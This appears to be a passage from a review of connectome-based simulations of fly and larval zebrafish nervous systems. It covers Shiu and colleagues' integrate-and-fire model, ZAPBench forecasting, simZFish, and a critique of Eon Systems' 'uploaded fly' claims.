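When neuron j spikes, the input to neuron i changes 1.8 milliseconds later:

gᵢ → gᵢ + 0.275 sⱼ nⱼᵢ

Here nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from j to i, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The resting voltage E is −52. The voltage responds with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, while the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

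All neurons share these values. Shiu and colleagues took most of them from earlier fly models and recordings. They took the synapse counts from FlyWire and the signs from the predicted transmitters, treating neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. They tuned only the effect of one synapse, which they set to 0.275 so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 reaches about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the first segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

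A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to spike. Dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests that 26 simultaneous synaptic inputs would be enough, but this would be true only if the voltage jumped at once. In the model, the voltage rises slowly while the input fades. If N excitatory synapses are active at the same moment, solving the two equations gives

v − E = 0.275N × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) / 3

with t in milliseconds. This peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 16 percent of 0.275N. Each synapse therefore contributes only about 0.043 millivolts, and the number needed is

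7 / 0.0433 ≈ 162 synapses

These synapses can belong to one sending neuron or to many. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, found that most connections in the network have fewer than 100 synapses, while the strongest excitatory one has 1,897. So a single spike from most neurons cannot make another neuron spike. But repeated spikes add up, and if the sending neurons fire 100 times a second, about 51 synapses are enough to bring the receiving neuron's average voltage to threshold.

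The model brain is silent until someone stimulates it, which makes the results easy to interpret because any activity must result from the stimulation. But inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model cannot reproduce pathways that work by releasing neurons from constant inhibition.

### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues began with feeding because the whole circuit, from taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis, lies inside the FlyWire map. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head in the model, activity spread to between 45 and 455 neurons, depending on how fast the sugar neurons fired. The motor neuron MN9 responded more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which curve the proboscis towards the side where they taste food.

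The researchers then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the effects with experiments on flies. In some experiments, they used the same optogenetic methods as worm researchers, activating a cell type with red light or silencing one with green light.

| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to respond to sugar respond in the model? | 10 of 10 |
| Can each of these ten trigger extension of the proboscis? | 8 of 10 |
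| Does silencing five types that flies need for the sugar response weaken it by at least 20 percent? | 3 of 5 |
| Which of 106 cell types in the feeding region trigger extension? | 101 of 106 |
| Does silencing six types predicted to matter for the water response weaken it? | 5 of 6 |
| Does silencing five types predicted not to matter leave it unchanged? | 4 of 5 |

The fourth test is the largest, but the fly model's 95 percent accuracy on it looks more impressive than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types made real flies extend the proboscis, so always predicting no extension would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model correctly identified ten of the 14 types and gave one false positive.

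The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit MN9, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Earlier work had linked these neurons to an attraction to mild salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as predicted.

In a separate test, on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model was more accurate than a prediction from direct synapse counts alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but only JO-CE strongly activated it, both in the model and in calcium imaging of flies. A possible explanation from the model, which Shiu and colleagues have yet to test in flies, is that JO-F also excites three other neurons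 that inhibit aBN1.

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Excluding the test of 106 cell types, 84 percent agreed. When they changed the strength of every synapse by 30 percent in either direction and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, overall accuracy fell only to between 85 and 88 percent. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste and Ir94e no longer inhibited feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1 to 16 percent.

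Some of the model's errors have likely explanations. Activating the cell type Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no effect in the model, probably because Phantom inhibits an inhibitory neuron that is already silent there. Usnea, a cell type the model also mispredicted, probably relies on neuropeptides. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted an enzyme that Usnea needs to produce them, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

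### Training the unknown numbers on a task

Modellers could estimate some of the missing numbers for the fly's visual system without recording any neurons. Each of the eye's roughly 700 to 900 facets has a column of neurons behind it, and the cell types and connections are much the same in every column. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined partial reconstructions into a wiring diagram for 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

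Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike, so the model uses graded voltages. Its equation can take the form

τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − E) + Σⱼ s α nᵢⱼ max(Vⱼ, 0) + Iᵢ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, s is the sign and I is the input from light. Each cell type has its own response time τ and resting voltage E. Each pair of connected types has its own α, the strength of a single synapse. This sharing leaves only 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million if the connections were unknown.

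Lappalainen and colleagues set these numbers by training the network to detect motion:

1. They fed film clips to the model's light-sensitive cells.
2. A small additional network read the activity of the model neurons and estimated how each part of the image was moving. It received only the activity at that instant, so the fly network had to compare the present with the past.
3. A learning algorithm adjusted the 734 numbers, along with those of the additional network, to reduce the error.

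The researchers trained 50 models in this way and compared the ten best with neural responses from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The models' typical prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect moving bright and dark edges. These predictions are good for models trained without neural recordings, but most concern which stimulus a neuron responds to more strongly, rather than its exact voltage over time.

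Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the models still predicted responses to brightness well but predicted responses to direction poorly. Models built using only which cell types connect, without the details for individual neurons, predicted activity poorly even after training.

Training did not always give neurons the correct responses. The neuron T4c detects upward motion in real flies. It did the same in one group of trained models, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. These groups had average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 on the motion task, so the upward and downward models were almost equally good at it. In the downward models, two of the neurons that inhibit T4c had swapped their responses to brightness. A researcher could therefore rule out the incorrect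 models by recording T4c alone, and would then also know how the other two neurons respond.

### How many neurons to record

In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this possibility in theory. They used one artificial network as a stand-in for the brain and trained a second to reproduce its activity. The second had the same connections, but its cell properties were unknown at the start. The connections alone often left the activity almost unconstrained. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, and *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* draws the same conclusion from this line of work.

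Recording a few neurons can reveal a lot about the rest of the network because each neuron's activity reflects the neurons that feed into it. If a model gets an unrecorded neuron wrong, it will usually get some of the recorded ones wrong too. But the theory assumes that the strengths of the connections are known. A fly connectome gives only synapse counts and predicted signs, so a real fly would probably need more recordings than an ideal network of the same size.

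A method that needs only a few neurons would suit the fly especially well, because its brain is hard to film. Flies breathe through air-filled tubes that branch throughout the body, including the brain. Light bends when it passes between air and tissue, and some of it is reflected. About 2.5 percent of light that hits such a boundary head-on bounces back, roughly a hundred times as much as at a typical boundary within the tissue. Light inside the tissue that meets a tube at a shallow angle cannot enter it at all. The tubes therefore deflect both the light that excites an indicator and the light it emits, and neurons behind them blur together. Worms and larval zebrafish have no such tubes.

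The fly's hard, opaque outer layer is another obstacle. For some of their recordings, Shiu and colleagues glued the fly's head in place, opened it and cut the oesophagus because it blocked their view of the feeding region. They filmed one cell type at a time, at less than one volume per second. Such recordings are good for checking a prediction about a named neuron but do not show activity in the rest of the brain.

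### Why these models did better than the early worm models

The explanation is partly biological. Many fly neurons spike, so an integrate-and-fire model suits them better than it suits worm neurons. Shiu and colleagues could also use predicted transmitters to label each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory, while the worm modellers of 2005 had to use an algorithm to find the connection weights.

Flies also have many copies of most cell types. The male has an average of 14 neurons per type, compared with fewer than three per class in the worm. Errors in individual synapses partly cancel out when many similar neurons act together, and a modeller can use one set of numbers for the whole type. Few of the possible connections between fly neurons exist, and Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They copied a network's connections,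 but not their strengths, into a second network and trained it on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did.

The fly models also faced easier tests. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all, in short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, and did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The Princeton group's worm model had to predict the size of the response for every pair of neurons in the head. The fly model might also score poorly on that test.

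Both fly models leave out gap junctions, neuropeptides and changes in synapses with experience. Shiu's model also ignores the shapes of neurons and all differences between cell types except their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. A survey that Shiu co-wrote after joining the company Eon Systems lists diversity of cell types as a requirement for a minimal brain emulation, which this model does not meet. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that the simplifications limit such models to predictions about groups of neurons. That seems too strict for the feeding circuit, where Shiu's model was often right about single cell types, but it may hold for circuits with more feedback.

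### Tests on a second fly

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tried Shiu's equations and parameters on the BANC map without retuning them. They chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success before each test. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working when they shuffled the connections.

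Seven of the 15 passed:

- Sugar activated MN9, and bitter taste suppressed it.
- Two combinations of neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump.
- Two types of steering neuron changed the activity of leg motor neurons on one side.
- A grooming neuron activated the front legs.

Four pathways failed, and the other four worked only under special conditions or gave an unclear result. In the escape circuit, the giant fibre should activate a motor neuron that powers the jump, but the signal did not get through. The giant fibre has only 13 chemical synapses on the two copies of that neuron. In a real fly, gap junctions also join these cells. When Minnick and colleagues added an artificial connection as strong as 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron began to respond.

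Some steering neurons turn a walking fly by reducing the activity of the legs on one side. The model could not reproduce this while its network was silent, because there was no activity to reduce. When every neuron received weak random input, the model began to show the reduction, although for the neuron DNa02 the effect narrowly missed the threshold set in advance.

Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of the target neuron's synapses. All seven measured pathways that supplied 0.03 percent or less failed. This gives biologists a rough way to tell when the wiring alone is likely to be informative, but the 2 percent figure depends on the model's settings and might not hold in living flies.

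The sugar result shows how much those settings depend on the map. Shiu and colleagues had tuned the model to make MN9 respond strongly when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. With the BANC map, MN9 was silent at that rate and fired only about twice a second when the sugar neurons' rate was doubled to 200. The two flies may differ, and the maps were also made with different methods for finding synapses. The average Kenyon cell, a neuron involved in learning about smells, has about 37 outgoing connections in BANC and about 200 in an earlier map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a similar problem in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Settings that work for one map may therefore need retuning for the next, even if the biology is the same.

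### Smell and learning

The model did much worse on smell when Minnick and colleagues compared it with recordings. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, so different odours activate mostly different cells. In the model, each of two odours activated 68 percent of these cells, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. Once the activity started, it continued without an odour.

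The cause was a loop in which two groups of neurons kept exciting each other. In real flies, much of the excitation in this loop passes through gap junctions, but the model treated all the chemical synapses as fully excitatory. Reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15 percent of its original strength lowered the typical share of active Kenyon cells to about 7 percent. The software had also wrongly predicted that the APL neuron, which normally keeps Kenyon cells quiet, was excitatory. Correcting this error alone lowered the share only to 42 percent.

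These errors matter when adding learning to the model. Flies learn to avoid an odour by weakening the output synapses of the Kenyon cells that were active when something bad happened. If most Kenyon cells are active whatever the odour, the fly learns the same thing about every smell. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds this kind of synaptic weakening to Shiu's network and reports learning specific to the trained odour. But the model also needed several components found in neither the connectome nor Shiu's original model, and two of them change how the model processes odours. The result shows that a network with this wiring can learn, but not that real flies learn by the same steps.

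### Does the real wiring win fairly?

Shiu and colleagues tested the importance of the wiring by shuffling the strengths of the connections. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, explains why comparisons of this kind can mislead. Modellers often adjust the unknown numbers until the real wiring works, then use the same numbers for the shuffled wiring. This favours the real wiring even if it is no better. In a simple case, the false advantage is

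σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is the spread of the scores across different settings, ρ is the correlation between the scores of the two wirings, and λ increases as the modeller becomes more selective. Suppose σ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, and the modeller keeps the half of the settings that work best with the real wiring. Then λ is 0.8, and the real wiring appears better by 0.04 when there is no true difference.

The gap in the sugar test is so wide that this bias probably explains little of it, but a fairer test would retune the synapse constant for each shuffled network. Liu found a clearer case of this bias in the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. A mirror image of the fly's wiring should detect motion about as well as the original, and it nearly did with settings that Liu constructed. But with the settings trained on the real wiring, it did worse than a spatially shuffled network in all 50 trained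 models. *FlyHack* (2026) examines the same visual model, and according to Liu its conclusions about how the circuit works depend on which trained version one studies and how one interferes with it.

Liu also built a model of the mushroom body, the part of the brain that contains the Kenyon cells, and had it learn 60 odours in sequence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons scored 0.09 higher than a version that shuffled the cells' identities. The advantage remained when Liu tuned each version separately. But when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with recordings from flies, the shuffled version scored 0.09 higher.

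The result depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to the α′β′ subtype. Imaging studies suggest about 44 percent, and at that level the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Real flies do learn, so something in the model must be wrong. However Liu tuned the models, separate dopamine connections for reward and punishment improved learning, and the compass circuit needed its real wiring to keep a stable record of the fly's heading.

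## The larval zebrafish: recording most of a vertebrate brain

The fly models began with a wiring diagram and few recordings. In the worm, the first brain-wide recordings came 27 years after the wiring diagram. Zebrafish researchers started with recordings. They recorded activity across most of the larval brain in 2013, and proofreaders are still correcting the wiring diagram of a fish recorded in this way.

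A larval zebrafish's brain is transparent and about 0.9 millimetres long, so a microscope can record activity in nearly all of it. But tracing its roughly 100,000 neurons by hand would take about 5,000 years at the pace of the worm project.

### From one volume a second to two hundred

In 2013 Misha Ahrens, Philipp Keller and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus used a light-sheet microscope to scan a larva's brain about 0.8 times a second, and could distinguish more than 80 percent of its neurons. A year later a Janelia team made similar recordings while the fish responded to what it saw, as reported in The Scientist's *Zebrafish Brain in Action*. The recordings in *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion*, from 2016, reached about two scans a second.

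*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used recording today. It covers 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old larva for two hours, measuring each one every 0.914 seconds. Like the earlier recordings, it measures calcium, which blurs spikes together.

Voltage imaging is about 200 times faster but covers fewer cells. Zeguan Wang, Edward Boyden and colleagues at MIT reported 25,000 to 33,000 neurons per fish in a 2023 preprint. But in the published version, *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, they found 17,419 to 25,552 likely neurons in each of four fish and kept 12,935 to 19,039 of them. They discarded the rest because passing blood cells bent the light and produced flickers that looked like spikes.

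The microscope photographs one plane at a time, so at a given camera speed, covering more planes means recording each one less often. At 6,000 pictures a second, it can record 30 planes 200 times a second or 20 planes 300 times a second. With 20 planes, the gaps between them are 10 micrometres. A typical neuron is under 7 micrometres across, so many would fall between planes.

Faster imaging also shortens the recording. The laser was about 33 times as strong as in calcium imaging, and the indicator lost half its brightness in about three and a half minutes. Most trials lasted 35 seconds. The best fish yielded 3.8 million measurements a second, against 78,000 for the ZAPBench fish, but a whole trial contains only about a quarter as many as the two-hour calcium recording. Even 200 volumes a second is too slow for this indicator, which responds in under a millisecond. When Wang and colleagues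 filmed a single plane 1,000 times a second, they found that filming at 200 would have missed 30 percent of the spikes.

The share of the brain that these recordings cover depends on how many neurons a larva has. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the ZAPBench recording's coverage at 70 to 80 percent. Wang and colleagues assumed a total of 78,000 neurons when they described their coverage as up to a quarter. But the new wiring diagram of a six-day-old larva contains about 140,000 neurons. By that count, the calcium recording covers 51 percent and the best voltage recording covers 14 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the electron microscope covered a larger volume than the light-sheet microscope, which cannot reach some cells on the brain's underside.

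### Swimming without moving

Both teams held the fish's head in place and paralysed its muscles. (The main text of *ZAPBench* describes the tail as free to move, but the detailed methods describe a paralysing toxin.) A paralysed fish still sends swimming commands to its tail. Lueckmann and colleagues picked these up with electrodes on the tail and used them to control a pattern of stripes projected below the fish:

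stripe speed = drift speed − gain × swimming strength

When the fish tried to swim forward, the stripes moved backward, as a riverbed would seem to. The gain set how far the fish appeared to travel with each attempt.

The fish therefore saw the result of its swimming but, unlike a free fish, did not sense acceleration in its inner ear or water flowing along its skin. These recordings give a model no data on how the brain uses those signals, or on hunting and other behaviour that requires a moving body. Freeing the tail is difficult when recording at high speed. Wang and colleagues tried it first, but the movement ruined the voltage signals.

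### Forecasting the next half-minute

ZAPBench (Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark) tests models on the two-hour recording. A model receives 4 or 256 time steps of activity (about four seconds or four minutes) and predicts every neuron's activity for the next 32 steps, about half a minute. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded brightness, as a fraction of each neuron's baseline.

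The recording has nine parts:

| Condition | What the fish saw |
|---|---|
| Gain | Drifting stripes, with swimming having a weak or a strong effect |
| Dots | Flickering dots that sometimes all moved right |
| Flash | Light and dark, alternating every 30 seconds |
| Taxis | Light or dark on each side separately |
| Turning | Stripes moving forward, backward, left or right |
| Position | A one-second push forward, a pause, then steady drift |
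| Open loop | Drifting stripes that swimming could not affect |
| Rotation | Stripes rotating in either direction |
| Dark | Nothing |

Models train on 70 percent of each condition except taxis, which Lueckmann and colleagues reserved to test whether a model can predict activity during an unfamiliar stimulus. They compared five models against two simple rules for predicting a neuron's activity. One rule uses the neuron's recent average activity, and the other uses its average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

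Most models beat these rules, but often only slightly. With four seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus rule at the end of the half-minute. With four minutes of context, a model called Time-Mix did about as well as the more complex ones, although it predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past. Many of the stimuli repeated roughly once a minute, so a model could predict a neuron's next response from its earlier ones. Low error on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model captures how neurons affect one another.

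The best model for short contexts worked directly on the three-dimensional video. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) reported that its error was about 8 percent lower than the best alternative's when predicting one step ahead. To test whether the model was using relationships between neurons, they moved each neuron's signal to a randomly chosen cell and retrained the model. The average error over the half-minute rose from 0.0267 to 0.0272, so the arrangement of activity in the brain reduced the error by only about 2 percent.

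AI systems now write competitive forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program that combines each neuron's recent activity with a learned summary of the whole brain's state. *Aster* (2026) reports that another AI system's program matched the video model's one-step error of 0.0182 using 1/190 as much computing. Neither program used data on the fish's wiring.

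### Why other fish did not help

Language and image models often improve if they first train on a large general collection of data. Immer and colleagues tried this with recordings of other larvae:

| Training data | Test error |
|---|---|
| The ZAPBench fish only | 0.02573 |
| Two other fish first | 0.02590 |
| Eight other fish first | 0.02591 |
| The ZAPBench fish, with about 14 percent more data | 0.02534 |

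Training on a few more minutes of recording from the same fish helped more than training on hours from eight others. Immer and colleagues suspect this is because signal and noise differed between the recordings. The training method may also be part of the reason. Nobody had marked the neurons in the other fish, so the first stage of training had to predict points in the image instead of cells.

More data from one fish is hard to get, because the laser light eventually harms it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Raising the data by a factor of 8/7 cut the error by 1.5 percent, which corresponds to

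error ∝ D^(−0.11)

where D is the amount of data. At that rate, halving the error would take more than 400 times as much data, or several weeks of continuous recording. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and part of the error is noise that no model could predict, but longer recordings alone look like a poor route to an accurate model.

### How the brainstem holds the eyes still

Some smaller models explain more. After a brief command turns a fish's eye, neurons in the brainstem must keep firing to hold it there. A neuron's activity would normally fade within a fraction of a second. Theorists had long proposed that the neurons keep one another active through positive feedback. If r is their activity, τ is how quickly it would fade alone, and w is the strength of the feedback, then

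τ dr/dt = −r + wr

and the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). With τ at 0.1 seconds, a w of 0.9 holds the signal for about one second and a w of 0.99 holds it for ten.

Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, looked for this feedback in the wiring of about 3,000 reconstructed brainstem neurons. They found one group of strongly connected neurons that controls body movements and another that controls eye movements. The eye group contains two loops, each made of three blocks of neurons, which could supply the feedback. They used a network model built directly from the wiring to predict how individual neurons would represent eye position, and calcium recordings agreed statistically with the predictions.

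Synapse counts do not give the value of w, and a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 would halve the holding time. The wiring is therefore better evidence for which neurons carry the signal than for how long they hold it. Still, the wiring diagram succeeded in a circuit with a lot of feedback, the kind of circuit where the fly models had trouble.

### A simulated fish and a robot

simZFish, by Liu, Loring and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*, models the reflex that keeps a larva from drifting downstream. When the scene below moves, the fish turns and swims with it. The simulation works as follows:

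1. Two cameras serve as eyes, and model retinal cells detect motion in four directions.
2. Neurons in the pretectum, a visual area, combine the signals from both eyes. They respond more slowly during a swim, which reduces the effect of motion the fish causes itself.
3. One group of command neurons sets how strongly the fish swims, and another sets which way it turns.
4. The swimming signal builds up, with some random noise, until it reaches a threshold and starts a short burst of swimming.
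5. Model spinal circuits bend a jointed body in simulated water, which changes what the cameras see.

The simulated fish swam and turned much as real larvae do. When Liu and colleagues showed it new patterns, some of its model neurons responded in ways that nobody had reported in real fish. They then found neurons with such responses in living larvae, which supports the model much more strongly than the swimming alone.

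They also put the circuit into an 80-centimetre robot, which held its position in a Swiss river. Auke Ijspeert, whose laboratory built the robot, said in Wevolver's *Roboticists reverse engineer zebrafish navigation* that this showed vision alone can be enough to hold position. Real fish may also use other senses. The part of the model between the retina and the spinal cord has only 36 units, each standing for a population of neurons, and it covers a single reflex.

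### Testing what a wiring diagram adds

Because every connection in simZFish is known, it can be used to test whether models that predict neural activity also recover the right connections. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) recorded the activity of its 36 units and had an AI system write hundreds of programs to predict it. The best program had just over a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods on familiar stimuli, but did badly on a new one. In simZFish, one group of pretectal neurons feeds a second. The program had largely missed these connections and relied instead on connections within the second group that don't exist in simZFish.

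They repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including which connections existed but not their strengths or signs. The best program now performed much better on the new stimulus. It also recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, and its error in connection strengths was more than 30 times smaller.

Without sensory input, even the true circuit predicted worse than a rule that repeats each unit's average, because the circuit's activity died away. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore suggest using a connectome to find the sensory neurons in the ZAPBench fish and giving models the activity of those neurons as input.

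The test was easier than working with a real fish because the researchers could see every unit a thousand times a second, with almost no noise. In the real fish they see perhaps half of the neurons about once a second, and smells, sounds and touch may affect the brain without anyone recording them.

### The connectome of the recorded fish

After the ZAPBench recording, the team sliced the same fish's brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. As of December 2026, the fish's connectome is available only as an unfinished draft. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a joint project with Harvard and Google that has mapped a six-day-old larva with about 140,000 neurons and matched the map to the larva's recorded activity. The page does not name ZAPBench, but the larva's age, the institutions and the experiment all match those of ZAPBench.

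Janelia planned a fairly complete draft for the end of July and gives laboratories access on request. Proofreading should take about 35 person-years, or half an hour per neuron, the same as for the fly. Laboratories that use the draft must agree not to submit papers or preprints before 1 December 2027, so the results of the obvious test, whether the real wiring improves forecasts on ZAPBench, may not be public before then.

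*Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a 2026 conference abstract from Harvard, uses what appears to be the same dataset, under the name Fish 2.03, to find feedback circuits within and between brain regions.

Harvard and Google have also released Fish1, a dataset from a different larva, seven days old, and anyone can help proofread it. It contains 187,053 cell bodies. Genetic labels mark 26,915 cells as excitatory and 14,510 as inhibitory, a distinction that electron microscope images alone don't show. But Fish1 has no matching recording of neural activity.

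### Why nobody can activate every neuron

In the worm, the Princeton group activated one neuron every 30 seconds. At that rate, activating 100,000 neurons once each would take 35 days without a break, ten trials each would take almost a year, and activating every pair once would take about 4,750 years. Researchers usually record larvae between five and seven days old, and light damage forced the ZAPBench session to end after two hours, which is enough time to activate 240 neurons.

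Activating neurons faster would save time but make their effects harder to separate. At one neuron a second, activating every neuron once would take 28 hours, but the slow calcium signals from successive trials would overlap. Activating 50 neurons together every 30 seconds would take 17 hours, but researchers could not tell which of the 50 had caused a response. The brain would also change during the experiment. Lueckmann and colleagues saw new cells appear and others migrate even during their two-hour recording.

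The Princeton group got around such limits by combining data from 113 worms, which works because every worm has the same named neurons. Zebrafish larvae share brain regions and many cell types, but a researcher usually cannot match a neuron in one fish to an exact counterpart in another. Experiments pooled across fish can therefore measure how one cell type affects another, but not the individual connections of a particular brain.

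Experiments on selected neuron types are already useful. In *Functional connectivity constrained simulations of visuomotor circuits in zebrafish*, researchers used light to measure how strongly certain pretectal neurons affect the command neurons for swimming. With these strengths, simZFish responded better to patterns moving at different speeds. Modellers will have to infer the strengths for the remaining neurons from wiring and ordinary recordings, as they have begun to do in the fly.

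*Danionella*, a tiny relative of the zebrafish, stays transparent as an adult, so researchers could spread experiments on one animal over weeks. However, its adult brain has several times as many neurons as a zebrafish larva's. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026), Janelia expects the number of its scientists working on *Danionella* to grow from about 10 to 100 or more.

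## Simulated flies with bodies in 2026, and what their behaviour proves

The simulated fish holds its position with only 36 model units between its retina and its spinal cord. In 2026 several teams connected much larger models, covering the whole fly brain and in some cases the nerve cord, to simulated bodies that walk, feed or fly. One company announced that it had uploaded a fly. The videos are hard to judge by eye because most of these bodies also contain software written or trained to move them, which can make a fly walk with almost any network attached.

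### Joining a brain to a body

Most teams use one of two published bodies. NeuroMechFly has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its second version added simulated eyes, a sense of smell and feet that stick to the ground. The other body, flybody, can also fly. Both run in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how objects move under forces. For a single joint, the calculation has the form

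I d²q/dt² = τ − b dq/dt − kq + F

where q is the joint's angle, I is its resistance to being turned, τ is the torque from the muscles, b is damping, k is stiffness, and F is the torque from gravity and contact with the ground.

The brain and the body then run in a loop:

1. The program works out what the fly would sense in its present position.
2. It sets the firing rates of the matching sensory neurons.
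3. The model nervous system runs for a short time.
4. The program converts the activity of chosen output neurons into torques at the joints.
5. MuJoCo moves the body, which changes what the fly senses.

The connectome helps with the third step but leaves most of the second and fourth open.

| Link | What biologists have measured | What modellers assume or train |
|---|---|---|
| Senses to neurons | Which neurons serve each sense | How fast they fire for a given stimulus |
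| Neuron to neuron | Synapse counts | Strengths, and signs predicted from images |
| Brain to nerve cord | What a fly does when certain neurons fire | How a firing rate translates into speed or turning |
| Motor neurons to joints | Which muscles many of the neurons serve | How much force each spike produces |

These assumptions can determine whether a behaviour appears. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both maps of the fly's brain and nerve cord in simulated bodies. The sensors that report leg position could fire up to 200 times a second, a limit that was a guess. When the limit was 100, a reflex that resists a push on the leg disappeared.

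The force of a muscle is similarly uncertain. In the simplest muscle in *The cyborg fly*, each spike raises the muscle's activation a by 0.4(1 − a), which then decays with a time constant of 12 milliseconds. A motor neuron firing steadily 100 times a second keeps the average activation at about 0.37 of its maximum. Doubling the rate raises it only to 0.54. The same spikes would have a different effect on the leg with a different muscle model.

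Many models take their output from descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, instead of from motor neurons. The modeller interprets the activity of a few descending neurons as signals such as "faster" or "left" and passes these to a separate walking program, which moves the legs.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of this kind of fly in March 2026. The fly follows taste cues towards food, shown as slices of banana. Virtual dust collects on it, so it stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that an emulated fly brain had produced multiple behaviours in a body for the first time. On 8 March, Eon's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

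Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The team had combined published parts: the integrate-and-fire brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the NeuroMechFly body, and, for the visual system, a network that Lappalainen and colleagues had trained to detect motion. Slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the walking.

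Every 15 milliseconds the program passed information between brain and body. A walking fly takes about 11 steps a second with each leg, so the brain could update its commands about six times per step. Eon's team warned that this might be too slow for some behaviours. Only a few kinds of neuron controlled the body:

| Model neurons | What their activity controlled |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering |
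| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| Antennal descending neurons | Grooming |
| MN9, a motor neuron | Feeding |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. The team compared its method to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. This is reasonable for predicting when the fly turns or stops to groom. But the natural-looking leg movements in the video came from the trained controllers, so they are not evidence that the brain model is right.

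Eon Systems also disclosed that the visual activity was "decorative", because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour. Neurons that detect approaching objects could activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the team had not yet given the body an escape behaviour. The team had also chosen some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. They wrote that the results did not prove wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

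Andregg had also mentioned that the map contained no motor neurons for the legs and that the simulated fly could not form long-term memories. "Upload" was still the wrong word, because nobody has shown that the model behaves more like the particular fly its wiring came from than like any other fly.

### Where the 91 percent came from

Andregg's post said the uploaded fly achieved "91% behavior accuracy" using the connections, their synapse counts, their signs and a simple neuron model. A reporter at The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what the figure meant.

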